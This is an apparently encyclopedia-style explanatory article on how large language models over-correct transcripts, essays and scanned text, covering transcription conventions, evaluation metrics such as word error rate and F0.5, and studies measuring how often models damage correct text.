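# Over-correction by large language models when editing transcripts and other source texts

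## What is over-correction, and when is an edit unwanted?

Over-correction means changing parts of a text that the task required the editor to leave alone. Large language models are prone to it when people ask them to correct a speech transcript, an essay or the text of a scanned page. Along with real mistakes, they change wording that was already right, usually to make the grammar tidier and the prose more formal, and they occasionally change the meaning. Whether a change is a fault depends on what the text is for. For example, a reader of meeting notes will want hesitations removed, but a speech therapist needs to see them.

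A corrected transcript is usually the work of two programs. The first, a recogniser, uses automatic speech recognition (ASR) to turn recorded speech into text. It works from the sound, so its mistakes tend to be real words that resemble the ones the speaker used. The second is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on requests paired with good responses, enables the model to act on a plain request such as "correct this transcript". The model usually receives the recogniser's text without the audio and writes the whole passage out again, so it has to reproduce every word that should stay as well as change the few that are wrong.

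Suppose a woman says in an interview, "Um, we was, we was told the clinic shut in March," and the recogniser writes "um we was we was told the clinic shot in March". The line contains a filler ("um"), a repetition, a dialect form ("we was") and one recognition error ("shot"). An editor could reasonably return any of these:

| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | Um, we was, we was told the clinic shut in March. |
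| Lightly cleaned | We was told the clinic shut in March. |
| Minimally corrected to standard English | We were told the clinic shut in March. |
| Rewritten as formal prose | We were informed that the clinic had closed in March. |

The recogniser's line is the source text, the text the model receives to edit. The task is post-editing, which means correcting a text that a person or another system has already produced. Changing "shot" to "shut" is a minimal edit because it removes a clear error and changes nothing else. Changing "told" to "informed that" is a fluency edit, which makes correct text read more smoothly, or at least more like writing. It also shifts the register, the variety of language that suits a situation, from that of conversation to something closer to that of an official letter.

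Fidelity is how closely the edited text keeps the source's meaning and style, as far as the task demands. The formal version loses the style and a little of the meaning. "Told the clinic shut in March" could mean that the clinic had already shut when she heard the news or that it was due to shut later, but "had closed" allows only the first reading. Changing "was" to "were" is a minimal edit only if the editor counts the dialect form as an error.

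### Transcription conventions

Professional transcribers follow written conventions about which disfluencies (fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-repairs) to keep. *Beyond Single Ground Truth* (Choi, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) compares three such conventions. A verbatim transcript keeps the speaker's words, including fillers, repetitions and non-standard grammar. A non-verbatim transcript drops the disfluencies and normalises the grammar. A legal transcript keeps hedges and exact phrasing, since "I think" and "I know" are different testimony, but the transcriber may change "I was go– going" to "I was going".

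So the non-verbatim convention requires deleting "um" from the clinic sentence, and the verbatim convention requires keeping it. Knowing that a transcript is non-verbatim may not be enough to decide whether to correct "we was". The non-verbatim rule that Choi and colleagues used would change it to "we were", while other descriptions of non-verbatim text have the transcriber remove disfluencies but keep the speaker's vocabulary and basic syntax. Disfluencies such as repetitions are a by-product of speaking in real time, whereas a dialect form follows a rule that the speaker applies consistently. Choi and colleagues give the example of habitual "be" in African American English, which sociolinguists transcribe as a feature of the grammar but a general-purpose editor is likely to mark as wrong.

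The choice of convention strongly affects what counts as an error. Choi and colleagues used about nine hours of interviews with 30 people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, and 29 people without it. Trained transcribers at the company Rev transcribed the recordings under each of the three conventions, and the researchers scored seven recogniser configurations against each set by word error rate (substituted, missing and added words as a share of the words in the reference). The same output from one Rev recogniser in verbatim mode scored 9.81% against the verbatim references, 10.46% against the legal ones and 17.38% against the non-verbatim ones. Added words account for the whole rise from 9.81% to 17.38%. They went from 2.18% to 12.26% because the non-verbatim references left out disfluencies that the recogniser had correctly transcribed, while missing and substituted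 words together fell from 7.63% to 5.12%. For speakers with non-fluent aphasia, the word error rate rose from 17.53% to 30.44%.

Rev's transcribers wrote the references and five of the seven configurations were Rev's own, so each mode probably fits its matching reference more closely than an outside system's output would. But the effect also appears in Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's open recogniser, which leans towards clean text and scored 23.85% against the verbatim references and 19.19% against the non-verbatim ones.

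### Making the convention a setting

If the right output depends on a convention, a system can let the user choose the convention. *Reverb* (Bhandari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a speech recogniser that does this. Rev trained it on 200,000 hours of English transcribed by people, 120,000 in verbatim style and 80,000 in non-verbatim, and the research version lets the user set "verbatimicity" anywhere between zero and one. To control the style, Rev added extra weights to the first and last blocks of the network's encoder and decoder, a method other researchers had designed for choosing the output language of a multilingual recogniser.

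On one podcast utterance, the verbatim setting produces "and and if you if you try and understand", and a little later "it's it's a it's a long list". The non-verbatim setting reduces these to "and if you try and understand" and "it's a long list". The halfway setting keeps the doubled "if you" but drops the stuttering before "long list". Bhandari and colleagues report that readers prefer the halfway style for captions, though they give no figures. The control only removes words, so all three versions keep "try and understand", which a strict copy-editor would change to "try to understand".

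Most recognisers have no such control, so their style depends on the training data. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, call this an uncontrolled latent variable, a factor that shapes the output although nobody sets or records it. For example, the same stammered sentence can come out as "I i [uh] li-like intended transcripts" or as "I like intended transcripts". They trained copies of Whisper-medium on mixtures of the two styles. When verbatim transcripts made up between 15% and 85% of the data, the recogniser sometimes wrote the disfluencies down and sometimes left them out, and users could not predict which. They then added mode tags, which are markers at the start of the decoder's input that name the style wanted. With the tags, the score for finding disfluencies stayed at about 80% across all the mixtures. Without them, the recogniser scored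 2% when only 10% of the data was verbatim.

Wagner and colleagues also compared verbatim and clean references for the same recordings. The two versions shared every content word but differed by 3.7% of words on a set of TED talks and by 12.1% on a set of meetings. The researchers attributed about 60% of Whisper's reported word error rate on the meetings to style rather than lost content.

A recogniser may have cleaned the source text before a language model edits it. A model that works from text alone cannot put back an "um" that the recogniser left out. Wagner and colleagues trained a mode that restores disfluencies to a clean transcript, but it also needs the audio.

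*SpeechSpectrum* (2026), written by much the same team as the aphasia study for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), proposes a wider range of choices. It treats a transcript as one point on a continuum with eight landmarks. These are a transcript with laughter, pitch and pauses marked, verbatim text, text with only some disfluencies kept, non-verbatim text, "standardized" text in which "gonna" becomes "going to", "enhanced" text with better word choice and sentence structure, bullet points, and a list of keywords. Every version must be derivable from what the speaker said, with no added information or inferred meanings. The formal version of the clinic sentence fails that test because of the words "had closed". One of the paper's own examples of enhanced text, in which a parliamentary transcriber adds a "Madame Speaker" that the member forgot to say,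 arguably fails it too.

The researchers tested whether people want this choice by showing 52 participants, recruited through academic and professional networks, transcripts in four of these versions and asking which best helped them answer each of six questions. Participants most often chose the verbatim version for judging whether a defendant sounded confident, and bullet points for a question about the events leading up to the crash in the same deposition. No version was the favorite for checking how long a patient's chest pain had lasted. The study recorded which version people preferred, not whether they answered better with it, so it supports offering a choice more than it supports matching a particular version to each task.

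*SpeechSpectrum* then gave the same questions to the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 and told it to answer as each of the 52 participants. The model's favourite answer matched the participants' favourite on three of the six questions. On most questions it gave the same answer for nearly every persona, although the participants had been divided. This is some evidence against letting the model choose the convention.

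### When formal prose is the goal

Many users want the kind of edit in the last row of the table. *Recording for Eyes, Not Echoing to Ears* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) defines a task for them called contextualized spoken-to-written conversion, or CoS2W. The editor must correct recognition errors and grammar and turn informal speech into formal writing, while preserving the content. In the paper's example, a podcast host's fragments about a Nolan film, including an "aha", become a single well-formed sentence, and the editor corrects two misheard names by consulting the podcast's written introduction. This would be over-correction throughout if the task were minimal correction, but it is the correct answer for CoS2W, and an editor who fixed only the names would have done too little.

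Their benchmark for the task, SWAB, contains 60 transcripts of meetings, podcasts and lectures in Chinese and English. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 wrote the first draft of each target text, and human annotators revised it. The annotators made about a fifth of GPT-4's paragraphs even more formal, and the finished targets were 85% as long as the originals.

An edit can go wrong even when this much change is allowed. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often put coherence ahead of faithfulness, inventing content to complete a fragment or leaving out a disorganised aside that carried information. It scored 7.32 out of 10 for faithfulness, but that figure is hard to interpret by itself because GPT-4 was also the grader and gave the unedited transcripts only 7.53. The examples of invention and omission are better evidence than the score, and they would be faults under any of the conventions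 above.

Cleaning a transcript can also have practical benefits. Liu and colleagues machine-translated a set of transcripts before and after GPT-4 converted them to written style. The conversion raised the translations' score from 57.07 to 61.9 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of closeness to a reference translation. Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026), in *Mind the Pause*, report similar effects in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Disfluencies in the input lowered scores by 2 to 4.7 points on BLEU, another translation measure, and by 0.5 to 1.6 points on a five-point scale for question answering. They also made synthetic speech sound markedly less natural.

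Kumar and colleagues say that deleting disfluent words is not a safe substitute for rewriting, because the remaining text is often ungrammatical or incomplete. A model therefore has a legitimate reason to change words next to a disfluency, which makes it harder to separate cleaning from rewriting. They also cite earlier work in which some self-repairs seemed to help comprehension, so the case for removal is stronger for some disfluencies than for others.

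### How human editors alter the record

Professional transcribers have long edited speech, and parliaments provide the best-documented examples. *Manual Post-Editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (Fong, Borsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage process at the Althingi, the Icelandic parliament. Contracted transcribers first type out the speech as accurately as they can, though they usually remove repetitions. In-house editors then correct transcription errors, fix the grammar and add context so that the published record is clear.

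Fong and colleagues tried a speech recogniser in place of the first stage on 239 speeches. For comparison, they asked the transcribers to type the same speeches as faithfully to the audio as possible, including the speakers' errors. In some of the texts, the transcribers still removed repetitions and repaired badly built sentences. Fong and colleagues thought this happened because the request went against the transcribers' normal work.

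Counting punctuation, the recogniser's output differed from the typed transcripts by about 20% of words on average, and from the final published text by about 24%. This suggests that the editors moved the text further from the speech, but the figures do not distinguish between kinds of change. Based on a weak correlation in their timings, the researchers estimated that an editor would still need more than two and a half times the length of a speech to prepare a flawless transcript for publication, which they attribute to reading it through.

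Hansard, the report of debates in the British Parliament, follows a rule written by a parliamentary committee in 1893, under which the report is "not strictly verbatim". Reporters omit repetitions and redundancies and correct obvious mistakes, but leave out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument. Alexander (2023), in *Speech in the British Hansard*, notes that "verbatim" can mean anything from a phonetic record to a text in a publisher's house style. He suggests asking instead whether the report is faithful to the speech as it would have been if people could talk in clear and coherent prose. Many of the edits that language models make to transcripts would meet this standard.

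Linguists have been less comfortable with the practice. A 1992 study by Stef Slembrouck found that Hansard's editors removed colloquialisms and regional forms and frequently deleted hedges and other signs of a speaker's attitude, according to a summary by Harry Eagles, a master's student who shadowed a reporter in the House of Lords in February 2020. Eagles saw a milder case himself. A peer had said "As someone who did not relish school holidays, she has in me someone" who would take the matter seriously. The opening phrase grammatically describes "she" instead of the peer, so the reporter rebuilt the sentence and added a "therefore", which made one fact about the speaker the reason for the other. An editor told the visiting students that Hansard aims to give the impression "not that one person said it, but that one person wrote it". A subeditor said that the office once removed contractions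 almost always but now often keeps them.

Removing words by order is different from copy-editing. Feldman (2025), in *Unfit for Hansard?*, notes that researchers have documented such removals in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

A single office may also use different conventions for different proceedings. The Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* calls for a readable account of chamber debates, with minimal alterations for clarity and a stricter approach when the subject is politically sensitive. For committees, it calls for reporters to generally keep witnesses' exact words, even where these are confusing or ungrammatical. The same edit could therefore be appropriate in a chamber transcript but unwanted in a committee transcript.

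Courts lean towards stricter transcription. Under the legal convention that Choi and colleagues describe, lawyers rather than transcribers decide whether a hesitation carries meaning. They do not describe how court reporters apply this rule. A strict rule does not guarantee a single result, since they cite an experiment Love published in 2021 in which eight trained forensic transcribers produced substantially different texts from the same unclear audio.

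A model's edit is not justified just because human editors make the same change. The parliamentary editors follow a published rule, and a Hansard reporter can replay the recording and passes the text to a subeditor. A language model given only a one-line request has no such rule, recording or subeditor unless someone supplies them.

### Uses that need the original wording

In language teaching, an edit is unwanted if it removes a learner's mistakes. Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, studied recordings of English speakers learning Spanish online. They had their transcribers preserve comprehensible pronunciations and forms that a native speaker would not use, because a speech recogniser may replace what a learner said with what the learner presumably meant. If a student says *la problema* and the transcript has the correct *el problema*, the teacher cannot give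 feedback on the article, and a program that estimates proficiency will count it as correct. A language model that corrects the transcript afterwards can cause the same problems.

Disfluencies are part of the data in clinical assessment, where clinicians use them to diagnose aphasia, distinguish its types and track recovery. The CHAT notation system, which researchers use for clinical and child speech, has codes for timed pauses and substituted sounds. Even Liu and colleagues, who aim to turn speech into formal prose, name diagnostic speech analysis as a field that requires verbatim text.

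Exact wording also matters in oral history, because an archived interview records how a person talked as well as what happened to them. An edit that changes the speaker's words to "we were informed that the clinic had closed" makes them sound like an official, when they may have been complaining about officials. A later reader who has only the edited text cannot tell whether the phrase came from the speaker or the editor.

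Small words can decide the meaning of legal evidence. *SpeechSpectrum* compares "I, I think we should go" with "I think we should go". The second is better for the minutes of a meeting, but a lawyer assessing how sure the speaker was may need the first. The paper also warns about double negatives. A witness who says "I didn't see nobody" most likely means that they saw nobody, but the literal meaning is that they saw somebody. An editor who tidies the sentence has to pick one reading, and the corrected transcript won't show that there was another.

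## How is over-correction measured?

The simplest way to judge a corrector is to score a transcript before and after the edit and see whether the word error rate (WER) has fallen. In symbols, with S substituted, D missing (deleted) and I added (inserted) words, and N words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate gives every error the same weight. In *mu-bench*, a benchmark of telephone speech, Li and Ray (2026) give the example of a caller who says "this is a cat". The transcripts "this is the cat" and "this is a cap" both score 25%, although only "cap" changes the meaning.

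Word error rate (WER) can hide over-correction because repairs to wrong words and damage to correct ones cancel out. A model that repairs 20 words and damages 20 others leaves the WER unchanged.

Comparing error totals before and after editing can give little indication of how many errors the model introduced. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows this with published results from a different task, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have spoiled anywhere from eight right answers, if it corrected none of the nine wrong ones, to 17, if it corrected all nine.

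### Splitting the total

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, split the change in WER into three parts. They align the reference with the transcript that went into the corrector and again with the one that came out, and each time they mark every reference word as right or wrong. Added words have no counterpart in the reference, so they count those separately. Then:

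fall in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / N

The equation is exact. WER counts the reference words that are wrong or missing, plus the insertions. Each repair lowers the number of wrong or missing words by one, and each damaged word raises it by one. "Insertions removed" is the number of insertions before the edit minus the number after it, so it is negative if the corrector adds words.

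In the clinic sentence, the recogniser wrote "um we was we was told the clinic shot in March". A model might lightly clean this to "We was told the clinic shut in March." Against an 11-word verbatim reference, the edit repairs one word ("shut") and damages three by deleting them ("um", "we", "was"), so the error count rises from one to three. If the reference is the lightly cleaned version, the same edit repairs one word, damages none and removes three insertions, so the count falls from four to zero.

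The equation does not count an edit that replaces one wrong word with another. In one of Kudryavtsev and colleagues' examples, a recogniser transcribed the drug name "oxiconazole" as "oxyconosol", and Gemini 2.5 Flash, working without the audio, changed it to "oxycontin". The edit counts as neither repair nor damage because the word was wrong both before and after, but the transcript now names a real and quite different drug. The split between repair and damage also depends on how the program aligns the texts when several alignments are equally good, but using a different rule to choose between them changed no reported rate by more than 0.02 percentage points.

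Kudryavtsev and colleagues also report two rates for whole utterances. The break-rate is the share of error-free inputs that contain at least one error after correction. The fix-rate is the share of faulty inputs that come out with fewer errors. The break-rate is the most direct measure of over-correction, because an error-free input needs no edits. But it rises with utterance length, so break-rates from different collections of recordings are hard to compare. A model that damages 1% of words at random will break about 10% of ten-word utterances and about 39% of fifty-word ones.

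### When does correction pay?

Whether a corrector helps depends heavily on the accuracy of the original transcript. Suppose a model repairs 40% of the wrong words and damages 2% of the right ones, ignoring insertions. In a 1,000-word transcript with 50 wrong words, it repairs 20 words and damages 19, so the word error rate (WER) falls from 5% to 4.9%. With 200 wrong words, it repairs 80 and damages 16, so the WER falls from 20% to 13.6%.

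To put this generally, let *e* be the share of words that are wrong at the start, *r* the share of wrong words that the model repairs, and *d* the share of right words that it damages. For every word of text, the model repairs *re* words on average and damages *d*(1 − *e*). The WER falls only if *re* is greater than *d*(1 − *e*), which means that

*d* < *r* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

For a model that repairs 40% of the wrong words, the limits are as follows.

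| Words wrong at the start | Damage rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 10% |

So as recognisers improve, a corrector has to become more careful just to avoid making the transcript worse. Reitich derives the same condition for whole answers rather than words. If 95% of answers start out right, a model improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils. A model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 would therefore lower accuracy even if it fixed every wrong one.

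The condition is only as reliable as the rates used in it, which change with the prompt, the kind of text and the information supplied. In Reitich's experiments with arithmetic problems, rates averaged over easy and hard problems could give poor predictions when the mix of problems changed. Someone who measures *r* and *d* on transcripts of noisy meetings should therefore measure them again before using the model on clean dictation.

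Breaking even on WER may also be too low a standard, since WER gives a damaged word the same weight as an unrepaired one. If a user thinks one damaged word does as much harm as two repairs do good, the limits in the table halve.

### Counting edits

Researchers who work on grammatical error correction, mostly with essays by language learners, count edits instead of words and compare the model's edits with a human annotator's. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) gives the standard definitions. Precision is the share of the model's edits that match the annotator's, and recall is the share of the annotator's edits that the model made. Suppose the annotator only changed "shot" to "shut" in the clinic sentence. A model that makes this edit and also changes "told" to "informed" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

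The F-score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, which treats precision and recall alike. The field normally uses F0.5, with β at 0.5, because most researchers think it more important for an editor to be right when it makes a change than to catch every error. Written out in counts of edits, the formula becomes

F0.5 = 1.25 × right / (1.25 × right + wrong + 0.25 × missed)

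so a wrong edit weighs as much as four missed ones. The table compares two editors who work on the same text, which needs 80 edits.

| | Heavy editor | Light editor |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 100 | 40 |
| Right | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong | 55 | 10 |
| Needed edits missed | 35 | 50 |
| Precision | 45% | 75% |
| Recall | 56% | 38% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The choice of score can change which of two systems looks better. In *Efficient Grammatical Error Correction Via Multi-Task Training and Optimized Training Schedule*, Bout, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) trained a corrector from the language model BART, then adjusted it to favour the writer's next word over a new one. On a standard set of essays, the adjustment raised precision from 75.4% to 78.0% and lowered recall from 51.2% to 49.1%. On a scale of 0 to 100, F0.5 rose from 68.9 to 69.8, but F1 would have fallen from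 61.0 to 60.3.

Like WER, F0.5 is a single total that can hide differences. *Near Human-Level Performance in Grammatical Error Correction with Hybrid Machine Translation* (2018) describes a system that reached nearly 100% of the average human score, but with high precision and low recall, so it may have missed errors that a person would have noticed at once. Precision also doesn't distinguish needless edits from failed attempts to fix real errors. *CLEME2.0* (2024) scores them separately. For CAMB, the best system in the CoNLL-2014 competition, it gives an over-correction score of 0.470, meaning that 47% of the edits were unnecessary, and a score of 0.194 for edits in the right place that made the wrong change.

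F0.5 is also zero both for a system that changes nothing and for one whose every edit is wrong, so it can't be used on text with no errors, where changing nothing is the right answer. The I-measure, which Felice and Briscoe proposed in 2015, avoids this problem by comparing the edited text with the unedited one. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the editing made the text worse. According to the survey, its correlation with human ratings was between 0.82 and 0.92 on three kinds of text, while that of F0.5 was 0.92 on learners' exam essays but only 0.40 on text from Wikipedia.

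### How ERRANT finds the edits

A model usually returns a finished text, so a program has to work out what the edits were. The usual tool for English is ERRANT, which Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) introduced in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*. It labels every word in the original and corrected sentences with its part of speech and dictionary form. It then aligns the sentences, preferring to pair linguistically similar words, such as "guide" and "guided". Merging rules join neighbouring changes that belong together, and about 50 other rules sort the edits into 25 types, such as spelling, verb tense and word order, with an "other" category that includes paraphrases.

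An edit counts as right only if it covers the same words as one of the annotator's edits and makes the same change. But correcting "have eating" to "has eaten" could be one edit or two, and if the model's version has one and the annotator's has two, none of them match, even though the resulting text is the same. Bryant and colleagues therefore run ERRANT on the annotator's text as well as the model's, so that it divides both into edits in the same way.

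An older program, the M2 scorer, instead chooses the edit boundaries that give the system the best score. This merges wrong edits that are close together. If a model needlessly changes "is a cat" to "are a cats", M2 counts one wrong edit where ERRANT counts two. M2 is therefore likely to understate over-correction, and F0.5 scores from the two programs are not comparable. On the same essays, CAMB scored 37.3 with M2 and 33.4 with ERRANT. *CLEME* (2023) argues that ERRANT overcounts missed edits, which would make recall look worse than it is.

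### Scores for scanned text

For scans, the recogniser's mistakes are often single letters, so researchers tend to count characters. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, ranked systems by the character match error rate:

cMER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

Here H is the number of characters that match the reference, and S, D and I count the same kinds of error as before. Because insertions appear in both the numerator and the denominator, the rate can never exceed 100%. This keeps one extremely long output from dominating an average, but it also reduces the penalty for added text. If a model reproduces a ten-character reference perfectly and then adds ten more characters, the ordinary character error rate is 100% and the cMER is 50%.

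They added a preference score to show how consistently a system helps. Each text scores +1 if its cMER fell, 0 if it stayed the same and −1 if it rose, and the preference score is the average. For example, a corrector might cut the errors on one page from 200 to 50 but raise them from 5 to 10 on each of nine other pages of the same length. The total drops from 245 to 140, but the preference score is −0.8 because nine of the ten pages got worse. The score gives a page with one new wrong letter the same −1 as a ruined page, so it makes sense only alongside an error rate.

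Ehrmann and colleagues converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation before scoring, because they wanted to know whether people could search the archives. A model could therefore repunctuate a whole newspaper article without changing either score.

### Measuring style and meaning

None of these scores distinguishes a change of tone from any other change. To measure tone, researchers count features that tend to vary with it. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) uses 13 such features to compare personal stories with language models' rewrites. They include the frequency of function words (such as "the" and "of"), contractions, first-person pronouns and commas, as well as average word length and several measures of vocabulary variety.

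Such markers can show that a model pushes a large set of texts in one direction, but they are much less informative about a single text. Van Nuenen reports a related finding, that rewritten stories grow more alike, as a pattern across 300 stories rather than a test for any one of them. It is also unclear which shifts a reader would notice. The counts don't show whether anybody wanted the change either, since contractions disappear from both a good formal rewrite and a bad verbatim transcript.

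Van Nuenen reports each shift as an effect size, the average change divided by a standard deviation. For most markers this is the standard deviation of the texts themselves, but for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words it is that of the changes. An effect of 1 for commas therefore can't be compared directly with an effect of 1 for contractions.

Van Nuenen used sentence embeddings to check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage, and passages about similar things have similar lists. The models' rewrites from March 2026 had an average similarity to the originals of 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 means identical. Randomly paired stories scored 0.22. Van Nuenen concludes that the models had mainly changed the style rather than the content.

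The figures show that the rewrites stayed on the same subject. They are weak evidence that the facts survived, because random pairs are about different subjects and almost any retelling would score higher than they do. The stories averaged 244 words, and changing one word in a passage that long would barely change its embedding, even if the word were "not". Checking facts requires a person or a model to compare the two texts claim by claim.

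Scoring fluency with a language model is even riskier, because it can reward over-correction. The survey of grammatical error correction discusses one such measure, the Scribendi Score, which gives credit when a corrected sentence is more probable than the original and not too different from it. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "I ate the cake" than to "I ate the pie", so an editor could get credit for replacing "pie" with "cake", which changes the meaning.

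### The trouble with a single reference

The main objection to nearly all these scores is that a reference records only one acceptable correction. An editor who chooses another loses points, so some apparent over-correction may just be a difference of taste.

Bryant and Ng (2015) tested how much this matters in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?* by having ten native speakers of British English each correct the same 50 essays by students in Singapore. One sentence began "To put it in the nutshell". Some annotators changed "the" to "a", two shortened the phrase to "In a nutshell", one wrote "In summary", and one left it alone. All ten versions of the full sentence were different.

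The annotators also differed in how much they changed, from 2,391 edits to 5,560. When Bryant and Ng scored CAMB's output against each annotator, its precision was 39.6% against the one who made the most edits and 25.0% against the one who made the fewest. The system's edits were the same in both cases, so the choice of annotator changed its apparent over-correction by about 15 points.

Bryant and Ng answer the objection by using more references and comparing systems with human performance. For each sentence, the scorer uses whichever reference suits the output best. Human annotators averaged an F0.5 of only 45.9 when scored against one other annotator, but 72.6 against the other nine together. The CAMB system's score rose from 28.2 with one reference to 53.5 with nine. Bryant and Ng suggest dividing a system's score by the human score, which puts CAMB at 74% of human performance with nine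 references.

Using multiple references works well when a correction can take several forms, but less well for judging whether a correction was needed. With ten references, if one annotator made a fluency edit and another left the phrase alone, both choices pass. For a task that calls for minimal edits, a few references by annotators who have agreed on what to leave alone would be more useful than many by annotators who have not.

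Speech has the same difficulty, because the WER depends on the transcription convention used for the reference. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) reports this for African American English too. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024), McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues combined a verbatim and a non-verbatim reference for 16 hours of podcasts, and counted either wording as correct where the two differed. OpenAI's recogniser, as of March 2024, had a WER of 11.21% against the verbatim reference, 9.62% against the non-verbatim one and 5.45% against the combination. Using rules to remove fillers and repetitions from both the verbatim reference and the output lowered the WER only to 9.23%.

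A combined reference is fair if the user would accept either style. If the task is a verbatim transcript, a combined reference would hide a lot of over-correction, because a model could delete every "um" without penalty.

Spelling conventions also distort the count. If the reference has "postoperative" and the transcript has "post operative", the scorer counts one wrong word and one insertion, so a model that joins the halves is credited with fixing two errors. If the reference had "post operative" instead, joining the halves would count as damaging two words. Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that 77 of the 182 insertions in one set of medical transcripts were halves of compounds like this or of pairs such as "10 mg". They warn that one of their comparisons might reverse if the scorer ignored compounds and fillers.

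Li and Ray deal with such differences by having a language model, GPT-6 Astra, rewrite each transcript in the format of the reference. The same model then judges whether any error is significant. On 1,847 transcripts that people had also rated, its judgments agreed with theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Treating any difference in wording as an error gave a kappa of 0.10 on the raw text and 0.53 after the reformatting. However, the reformatting hid 12 of the 263 significant errors by rewriting them to match the reference. Because the judge counts only errors that change the meaning or misspell details such as names, a model could also replace every "told" with "informed" and still get a perfect score.

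## How often do models damage speech transcripts that were already right?

Researchers noticed over-correction soon after they began using large language models to repair transcripts. In *HyPoradise*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) released the first open benchmark for the task. A speech recogniser scores many possible transcripts of a recording and normally outputs only the most probable one. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the five most probable, known as an N-best list, and had it write a new transcript from them. The list carries some indirect information about the sound, because the candidates tend to differ where recognition was uncertain.

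Most of Chen and colleagues' results were encouraging. GPT-3.5, with no worked examples in its prompt, lowered the word error rate (WER) on 10 of 11 test sets, for example from 18.8% to 17.6% on speech recorded on a bus. But the models they retrained in full for the task raised the WER on telephone calls and on interviews in African American English, where the recogniser had made many mistakes. Their two printed examples of failed corrections came from audiobooks, where the recogniser had made few mistakes. On the harder of two audiobook sets, a version of the open model LLaMA-13B trained by a lighter method raised the WER from 3.7% to 3.8%. It changed the correct name "ward" to "warde", a spelling from the recogniser's second candidate, and dropped the first word of "Think he really needs it he pursued", probably because English sentences seldom begin with "think". The researchers called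 this over-correction and argued that a corrector should also have information about the sound.

Correction was riskier when the model had only one transcript to work from. Kudryavtsev and colleagues summarise three such results from 2023 and 2024. Gu and colleagues found that every language model they tested made the recogniser's output worse. Ma and colleagues found that the error rate rose when the prompt contained one worked example or none. Wei and colleagues found that models changed Chinese sentences that had no errors. These results were all totals or anecdotes, so they did not show how much of a correct transcript a model was likely to spoil.

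### Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the audio

Kudryavtsev and colleagues measured this directly between March and August 2026. Their main corrector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model that accepts audio as well as text. It corrected its own draft transcripts and those from a separate speech recogniser, each with and without the recording. In a fifth condition, the control, Gemini transcribed the recording again without seeing any transcript.

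The recordings came from three collections. One consisted of Wikipedia sentences on ten scientific subjects, which a speech synthesiser read out in Russian. The others were Russian audiobooks and English medical dictation. After the researchers excluded recordings with a missing output, 2,260 synthesised, 270 audiobook and 284 medical utterances remained. The separate recogniser was GigaAM for Russian and Whisper Large-v3-Turbo for English. The scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, so models could change them without penalty.

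The prompts without audio instructed Gemini to edit cautiously. In its own drafts, it was to correct only likely recognition mistakes and leave a fragment unchanged if unsure. In the recogniser's output, it was to fix word forms, names and terms without adding or deleting words. The prompts with audio instructed Gemini to produce a transcription instead, with the existing text as a hint or phonetic guide. For the recogniser's output, they also instructed it to trust the audio wherever the text clearly disagreed with it.

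The table gives the break-rate, the share of error-free transcripts that Gemini spoiled.

| Transcript given to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Synthetic Russian | Russian audiobooks | English medical dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own draft, without audio | 31.9% | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| Its own draft, with audio | 2.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Recogniser's output, without audio | 18.1% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Recogniser's output, with audio | 2.6% | 3.0% | 6.9% |

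In the synthetic collection, 79% of Gemini's drafts were already perfect, and its break-rate of 31.9% means it spoiled roughly 570 of them. The WER there more than doubled, from 2.39% to 5.17%. In the other two collections, Gemini broke about one in seven of the perfect drafts, but the WER did not show this damage. After Gemini edited its own drafts without audio, the WER was lower by 0.38 points on the audiobooks and 0.88 points on the dictation, though neither change is clearly different from zero.

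The break-rates for the audiobooks and dictation are rough. They are based on few error-free transcripts, have no confidence intervals and include changes that affect only spelling. Still, the rate was lower with the audio in all six comparisons.

In one of the damaged drafts, Gemini changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" when it had no audio, but left the phrase alone when it did. Both phrases are plausible in medical dictation, and nothing in the text alone favors the right one. In the synthetic collection, Gemini mainly damaged specialist vocabulary. Its drafts contained 69.0% of the specialist terms that the speakers used, but only 66.1% after it edited them without audio. The character error rate almost quadrupled while the WER roughly doubled, which suggests that Gemini was replacing whole words rather than respelling them.

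### What the audio can fix

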